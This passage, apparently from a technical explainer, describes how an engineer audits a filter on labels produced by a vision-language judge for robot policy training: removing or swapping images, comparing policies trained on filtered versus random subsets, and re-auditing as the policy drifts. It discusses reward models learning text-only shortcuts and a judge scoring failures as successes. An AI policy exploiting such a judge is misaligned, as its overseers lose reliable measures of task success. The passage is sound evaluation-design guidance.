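Next, the engineer runs the judge and the filter again with the images removed, and then with each image replaced by one that requires a different label. If the judge still chooses "open" for a closed drawer and the filter still accepts the label, the filter isn't testing the relevant evidence. The human checks show how often the labels that stay the same without images are wrong. It also helps to train one text-only model on labels from before filtering and another on an equally large sample from after filtering. If the second model predicts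 held-out labels more accurately, the filter may have concentrated the patterns that a reward model can learn without the images.

The most important test of filtering is whether the trained policy does its task. The engineer trains policies on all the labels, on the filtered labels, and on a random selection the same size as the filtered set, using several random seeds for each. The random selection shows whether any change comes from which labels were kept or from having fewer of them. People or a simulator should measure success, because the judge that labeled the data would count the same kinds of failures as successes.

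A filter that passes an audit once may fail later because the policy's behaviour changes as it learns. In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM on human preferences but left out the training that taught it how actions change the scene. The policy's success rate rose at first and then fell. They explain that the VLM was worse at judging the later behaviour because the human labels came from an early, weaker policy. The audit therefore needs fresh samples from the current policy. The VLAW team had an opportunity to do this because they recorded whether each real attempt had succeeded when they reset the robot.
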